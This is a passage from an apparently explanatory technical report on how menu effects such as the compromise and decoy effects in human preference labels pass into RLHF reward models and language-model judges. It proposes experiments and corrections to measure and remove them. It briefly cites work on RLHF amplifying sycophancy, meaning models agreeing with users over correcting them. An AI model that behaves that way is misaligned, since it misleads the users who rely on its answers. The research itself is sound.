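If b is 1 for every answer, this reduces to aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model. But if three answers have vectors of length 1 that point 120° apart, they form a cycle in which each answer beats the next 70% of the time (log-odds of 0.87). With more numbers per answer, the model can fit any set of pairwise preferences. Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on cyclic preferences, where a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing.

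This model trains on ordinary pairs, and its log-odds depend only on the prompt and the two answers. Any menu effect in the labels therefore becomes a fixed part of the preference between two answers, as in a standard reward model.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose instead training the language model towards a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats in pairwise votes. Their method chose blue in the colour experiment with or without green. It solves the problem of easy wins but not menu effects, because it takes the pairwise preferences in the labels as given.

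The choice functions of Pfannschmidt and colleagues take the rest of the menu as an input, so they can represent a menu effect. One of their designs gives each option a score of its own and adds the average of its pairwise scores against the other options on the menu. In their example, option a scores 1.1 and b scores 0.8 when the third option is c, but a scores 0.7 and b scores 0.9 when the third option is d. The preference reverses although the individual and pairwise scores stay the same. Simonson and Tversky's loss-aversion rule also adds up comparisons with each of the other options, so this design can represent their compromise effect. It has to learn from whole menus and the choices people made from them, and splitting the menus into pairs discards that information.

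| Model | Can fit cycles | Can respond to a third answer | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | No | No | Pairs |
| General preference model | Yes | No | Pairs |
| Context-dependent choice function | Yes | Yes | Whole menus and the choices from them |
| Bradley-Terry model with a term for the middle | No | Only through that term | Pairs, with a record of each screen |

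The last row is the simplest option for a developer who wants to remove a compromise effect from the scores. Let m be 1 for an answer that was in the middle of its screen and 0 otherwise, and fit

log-odds of B over C = r(B) − r(C) + c [m(B) − m(C)]

After training, the developer drops the last term and uses r alone. Beauchamp and colleagues corrected their estimates of people's attitudes to risk in much the same way.

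The correction works only if the same answers, or answers of the same kind, are sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the edge. If B had been in the middle on every screen, developers could not distinguish the effect of its quality from the effect of its position. Developers who show annotators more than two answers should therefore save the full menu with every label and vary which answers appear together.

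## Testing whether training amplifies or removes the effect

A listwise judge can inherit a compromise effect from its base model (the language model that developers train further) or learn one from its labels. Training may also weaken the effect or produce one that neither source had. To tell these outcomes apart, an experimenter compares the shift in each source with the shift in the trained judge. This table gives invented shifts in quality points, a unit that the correction for sharper choices below defines precisely.

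| Outcome | Shift in the source | Shift in the trained grader | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 0 | Both confidence intervals fall inside a margin set in advance |
| Inherited | 0.4 | 0.4 | The grader's shift matches the source's, and disappears when the source has none |
| Amplified | 0.4 | 0.8 | The grader's shift is larger than the source's |
| Reduced | 0.4 | 0.1 | The grader's shift is smaller than the source's |
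| Newly created | 0 | 0.4 | The grader has a shift, but its base model and its labels do not |
| Converted into a fixed taste | 0.4 | 0 | The menu no longer matters to the grader, but its preference depends on which menus the annotators saw |

A shift of zero after training doesn't prove that training removed the effect. A reward model that scores each answer separately always has a shift of zero, even if a menu effect in its training labels taught it to give some answers a fixed bonus.

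### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

One direct test is to give a base model and its tuned version the same menus. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) did this for the attraction effect and two other biases. The models acted as choosers rather than graders, picking among frying pans, phones, cars and properties described by price and quality. Each model's score was the increase in the target option's raw share of choices when the menu included a decoy.

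| Models | Expensive target, before tuning | Expensive target, after tuning | Cheap target, before tuning | Cheap target, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci and DaVinci-003) | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| T5 and Flan-T5 | +0.02 | −0.18 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Mistral and Mistral-Instruct | +0.03 | +0.24 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The researchers concluded that tuning introduces biases or amplifies existing ones. Their results for the other two biases fit this conclusion fairly well, but the decoy results are mixed, with only three of the six scores positive after tuning.

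Even the increases are hard to interpret. DaVinci chose the last option almost every time. When the options are shown in every order, a model that always picks the last one chooses the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, so it scores 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17 whatever the decoy looks like. If tuning made its choices depend on the content of the options but not on the decoy, its score would rise to zero without any attraction effect. The log-odds shift between target and competitor would be zero both before and after tuning. Flan-T5 chose the expensive target nearly 100% of the time without a decoy, so adding one could lower the target's share but barely raise it.

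Itzhak and colleagues also tested the base and tuned models differently. They scored the base models by the likelihood of each possible answer, correcting for answers a model favours regardless of the question. For the tuned models, they read the generated text. They also used a chat format for Mistral-Instruct and told it to reply with only its choice. A small check that applied the likelihood correction to tuned models gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring.

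The models being compared may also differ in more than one stage of training. OpenAI did not publish exactly how DaVinci-002 differed from DaVinci, so instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses) may not be the only difference. DaVinci-003 added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its decoy scores were higher than DaVinci-002's by 0.11 and 0.16. GPT-4 scored 0.38 for expensive targets, but its base model was not available for comparison.

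A developer who trains a judge can avoid much of this by saving a copy after each stage and testing every copy with the same prompts. They should measure the options' probabilities the same way each time and use log-odds instead of raw shares.

A change of format can also look like an effect of training. In the study by Rajput and colleagues, added labels strongly affected Qwen3.5-4B-Base but barely affected Kev-4B, which Lukassen and colleagues describe as a fine-tuned model from the Qwen family. However, Kev-4B scores each option separately, so added options would hardly affect it whatever its training data contained.

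### Correcting for sharper choices

Training usually makes a judge better at telling good answers from bad ones. Its log-odds then respond more strongly to every difference, including those caused by the menu. The menu's effect on the log-odds can therefore grow even if it stays the same size relative to the effect of quality.

Suppose a judge's log-odds of preferring one answer over another rise by 0.5 for each point that answer leads by on a ten-point quality scale, and adding answer C shifts them by 0.2. After training, the log-odds rise by 1.5 per quality point, and adding C shifts them by 0.6.

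| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds shift | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Response per quality point | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shift in quality points | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4 |
| Share for the favoured answer when both are equally good | 55% | 65% |
| Share for an answer one point better, without C | 62% | 82% |

The log-odds shift has tripled, but in both cases adding C has the same effect as making the favoured answer 0.4 points better. If a developer always takes the judge's most likely choice, the two versions make the same mistakes, because each picks the favoured answer unless its rival is more than 0.4 points better.

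To estimate both numbers, an experimenter needs pairs of answers with a range of quality differences, for instance by adding one or two factual errors to some of them. Independent raters score the answers, and a regression then separates the two effects:

log-odds of A over B = a + β × (quality of A − quality of B) + δ × (1 if C is on the menu, otherwise 0)

The shift in quality points is δ/β. Random errors in the raters' scores make β too small and the ratio too large, but by the same factor for both versions of the judge if both grade the same answers. A more serious problem arises if the base model hardly responds to quality, because β is then close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. The base model can't be compared fairly with the tuned version in that case.

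*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, by Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, uses a regression of this kind but varies purchasing cues instead of adding an option. Models read a cue that described the purchase as, for example, a treat or an ordinary purchase, then chose between a standard and a premium product. The regression has separate terms for how far the cue moves the log-odds, how the model responds to price or quality, and whether the cue changes that response. The cue often changed the response, but the direction varied between models and cues. Only 26% of model-cue combinations showed the pattern expected of people, in which quality matters more and price matters less when the purchase is a treat.

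If adding C changes β in the same way, no single ratio describes the effect. The experimenter can instead find the quality difference at which the judge is indifferent between A and B on each menu, and report how much that difference changes between menus.

The study also compared models of different sizes. All twelve models chose the premium product more often after a cue that suggested pleasure than after a practical one, on average more than twice as often. In the Qwen 3 family, the two largest models were less sensitive to the cues than the two smallest, but in the Gemma 3 family, the 27-billion-parameter model was about three times as sensitive as the 4-billion-parameter one. Letting the Qwen models reason first did not reliably reduce their sensitivity either.

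These comparisons use the share of premium choices without dividing by how strongly each model responds to quality, so part of the differences could come from some models choosing more sharply. They also can't show what instruction tuning does, because every model in the study was already tuned. The researchers suggest that tuning may work against any gain in rationality from larger model size, but they did not test this.

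The same correction matters when researchers compare judges with people. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. A one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's lead over its rival in citation diversity was associated with a 1.8-percentage-point higher chance of winning among human experts, and a 5.2- to 7.5-point higher chance among four language-model judges. The judges also responded much more strongly than people to unique content, so part of this gap could come from sharper choices. But sharper choices can't explain everything, because the judges disagreed about the number of citations. A one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's lead in citation count was associated with a 12.8-point lower chance of winning with one judge, and had no significant association with two others. These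 are correlations in pairwise comparisons, so they don't show how adding a third answer would affect preferences.

### Random seeds and swapped training data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, who also worked on *Instructed to Bias*, later asked in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) whether such biases come from tuning at all. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, then measured 32 biases in the resulting twelve models.

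Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared a tuning dataset, as we would expect if the biases come from pretraining rather than tuning. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well models fit their group, grouping by base model scored 0.10, by dataset 0.03 and at random 0.01. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other teams had tuned.

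They conclude that pretraining is the main cause. The evidence supports a weaker claim, since 0.10 is a loose grouping in absolute terms. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining data, so the experiment shows that the base model matters, but not why.

The results also show that tuning does not always amplify bias. In the original OLMo, tuning raised one score for belief bias (the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) from 0.00 to 0.53, but lowered another from 0.04 to −0.32, away from the human pattern.

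None of the 32 biases is a compromise, attraction or similarity effect. The 2023 experiments included the decoy effect but the 2025 experiments did not, so the later ones don't show whether any of these three effects comes from pretraining or from tuning.

For anyone planning a menu experiment, the most useful lesson is how much the seeds can matter. The runs in each row of this table differed only in their seed:

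| Bias | Model and data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group bias | T5 trained on Flan | −0.04 | −0.08 | +0.67 |
| Endowment effect | T5 trained on Flan | +0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| Status-quo bias | OLMo trained on Tulu-2 | −0.53 | −0.44 | +0.27 |

These are among the largest differences, and many other biases varied much less. But the three T5 runs had the same accuracy on a general knowledge test (51%), so ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the differences in bias. A researcher who had trained only the third T5 model would have reported a strong in-group bias.

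### An experiment with a known dose

Simulated annotators are useful here because the experimenter decides how strongly they favour the middle answer, whereas nobody knows exactly how large the effect is in real annotators' labels.

The experiment starts with several thousand prompts, each with four answers of increasing length, A to D. A fixed scoring rule, such as an existing reward model, gives each answer a quality score r. The simulated annotator sees {A, B, C} or {B, C, D} and chooses under Luce's rule, with a strength of e^(r + c) for the middle answer and e^r for the others. The log-odds of B over C then differ by 2c between the two menus, as in the overlapping-menu test. The bonus c is the dose, and the rest of the procedure is as follows:

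1. Create labels with c = 0, 0.25 and 0.5, which give shifts of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. Simonson's calculator experiment gave 0.57, so this range covers a realistic effect. Use the same random draws for every dose, so that the only labels that differ are those the bonus changes.
2. Create another set of labels in which the bonus goes to a randomly chosen answer on each menu. These labels are noisier than the control labels but don't favour the middle.
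3. Train a listwise judge on the whole menus, with several seeds for each set of labels.
4. Run the overlapping-menu test on new prompts, and convert each judge's shift into quality points.

The simulated annotators respond by exactly 1 per quality point, so their shifts are already in quality points. Invented results might look like this:

| Shift in the labels | Judge's log-odds shift | Judge's response per quality point | Judge's shift in quality points |
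|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 0.70 |

Each additional point of shift in the labels adds 0.6 points to the judge's shift. The ratio of output to input is therefore 0.6, which means training reduces the effect. Someone who tested only the middle dose and skipped the correction would calculate 0.60/0.5 = 1.2 and wrongly report amplification.

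The judge also has a shift of 0.10 when the labels have none. This shift may come from the base model or from training, and running the same test on the base model helps to tell which. If the base model has no shift, training created it. Repeating the whole experiment with a second base model, as in the 2025 study by Itzhak and colleagues, would show whether the ratio depends on the base model.

Using several doses also shows whether the ratio is constant. A judge might learn a strong preference for the middle but not a weak one, which a single dose could not reveal.

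The number of seeds needed depends on how much the results vary between training runs. If shifts from different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.10 quality points, the difference between two doses has a standard error of 0.08 with three seeds per dose and 0.05 with eight. More test prompts would not reduce this error, because it comes from variation between training runs.

Finally, the experiment should test the trained judges on a different trade-off, such as cautious versus decisive advice. If the shift appears there too, the judges have learned to favour the middle option in general, whereas a shift only for length means they have learned something narrower.

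### Shifted menus for reward models

A reward model that scores answers separately needs a different test. The experimenter trains two models on the same answers B and C, but with labels from different menus. Annotators for the first model saw {A, B, C}, and annotators for the second saw {B, C, D}. If c is 0.5 and C is really better than B by 0.2, the models should learn these score differences:

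| Menus behind the labels | s(B) − s(C), labels with the effect | s(B) − s(C), control labels |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| {B, C, D} | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gap between the two models | 1.0 | 0 |

The first model prefers B and the second prefers C, although they learned from the same kind of annotator. The ratio of output to input is the gap between the models minus the gap in the control, all divided by 2c. Here it is 1.0/1.0, so the whole menu effect has become a fixed taste. Before computing the ratio, the experimenter should divide each model's scores by its response to quality, as with judges.

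The comparison should cover prompts the models have never seen. A gap of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.2 on new ones would mean the models had mostly memorized which answers won and learned only a weak general preference for one length over the other.

The experiment could also use real annotators, randomly split between the two kinds of menu. Their compromise effect can't be set to zero, so a third group would have to see only B and C to provide the baseline. Differences in taste between annotators would also push the gap in the opposite direction through the similarity effect, so a small gap would not prove that the annotators ignored the menu.

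*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same kind of absorption for a bias from the annotators' state. In its example, the share of labels that favour one answer rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits both shares exactly would raise that answer's relative score by ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12.

### Amplification claims about other biases

A small difference in scores can have a large effect on the language model trained with them. RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. At the optimum, the log-odds between two answers change by the difference in their rewards divided by the weight of the penalty. With a weight of 0.1, a reward difference of 0.12 changes the log-odds by 1.2, which turns an even split into 77% to 23%.

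A claim that RLHF amplifies a bias could mean either that the bias grows in absolute terms or that it grows relative to quality. Here it grows in absolute terms, which matters to users because the bias is far more visible in the model's answers than in the labels. It does not grow relative to quality, because training also multiplies real differences in quality by ten, so the bias is worth as many quality points as before.

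Most published claims about amplification concern fixed preferences for a feature of an answer, which don't depend on what other answers are available. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the conditions under which training makes a model agree with users more often. In its analysis, only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a difference in reward between the two kinds. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that RLHF dramatically amplified a slight preference for long answers in the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) concludes that standard training turns subtle patterns in preference data, including length, into misplaced preferences. These findings about fixed preferences make it plausible that training would also amplify a fixed bonus for middling answers, but they don't show whether it would amplify a judge's response to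 a third answer.

Other evidence suggests that instruction tuning can reduce sensitivity to context. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much sentences in the prompt affected models' performance on a set of questions. Context lowered the performance of three base models by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5%, but that of their instruction-tuned versions by only 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5%. On a second dataset, tuning made some models more consistent and others less. The paper tested the effect of sentences in a prompt rather than of the options a model chooses between, so it doesn't settle the question either, but it is another reason not to assume that tuning always makes models more sensitive to context.

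### Training judges to resist bias

Developers can also try to train a bias away. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of twelve biases and a training method to reduce them. The biases include length, formatting, flattery, emotional tone, answer position and claims about what most people prefer. Every test compares two answers, so the benchmark does not measure the effect of adding a third.

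Their definition of bias might not cover a menu effect. Under it, an ideal verdict is any function of the quality of all the answers, and a judge is biased when something other than quality changes the verdict. A judge that always favours the answer of middling completeness responds only to quality, so it could count as unbiased.

The method adds answers to the training data that contain an error but have a feature that tends to mislead judges, such as a confident tone. Judges that write out their reasoning train on these examples with reinforcement learning. Reward models learn to score the good answer above several bad ones at once. That objective has the same form as Luce's rule for a larger menu, but the model still scores each answer separately.

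The main measure is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when the researchers add a misleading feature:

| Grader | Standard training | Bias-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge based on Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 12.2% |
| Reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% | 9.3% |

The Qwen judge's rate was 26.9% before any training, so standard training had already lowered it. The rate was 10.8% with one bias-aware example for every four ordinary ones, but between 11.1% and 15.1% with larger shares of bias-aware data. With equal numbers of bias-aware and ordinary examples, the judge's agreement with the labels on one general benchmark had fallen from 60.7% to 53.2%.

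However, the judge may have learned to penalize the misleading features instead of ignoring them. After bias-aware training, it was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the pairs with an added feature. Both reward models also did better on the altered pairs, while the untrained judge did worse. For most of the biases, the added feature was in the worse answer, so a grader could gain accuracy by penalizing it. The main measure can't detect this because it counts only correct verdicts that become wrong.

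It would be easy to make the same mistake with a compromise effect. If the middle answer were wrong in every training example, the judge would learn to avoid the middle, and the overlapping-menu test would show a negative shift. The best answer should therefore be in the middle as often as it would be by chance, and the correct order of B and C should be the same on both menus. As a control, a second judge should get the same amount of ordinary training, because standard training alone reduced the biases that Zhou and colleagues measured.
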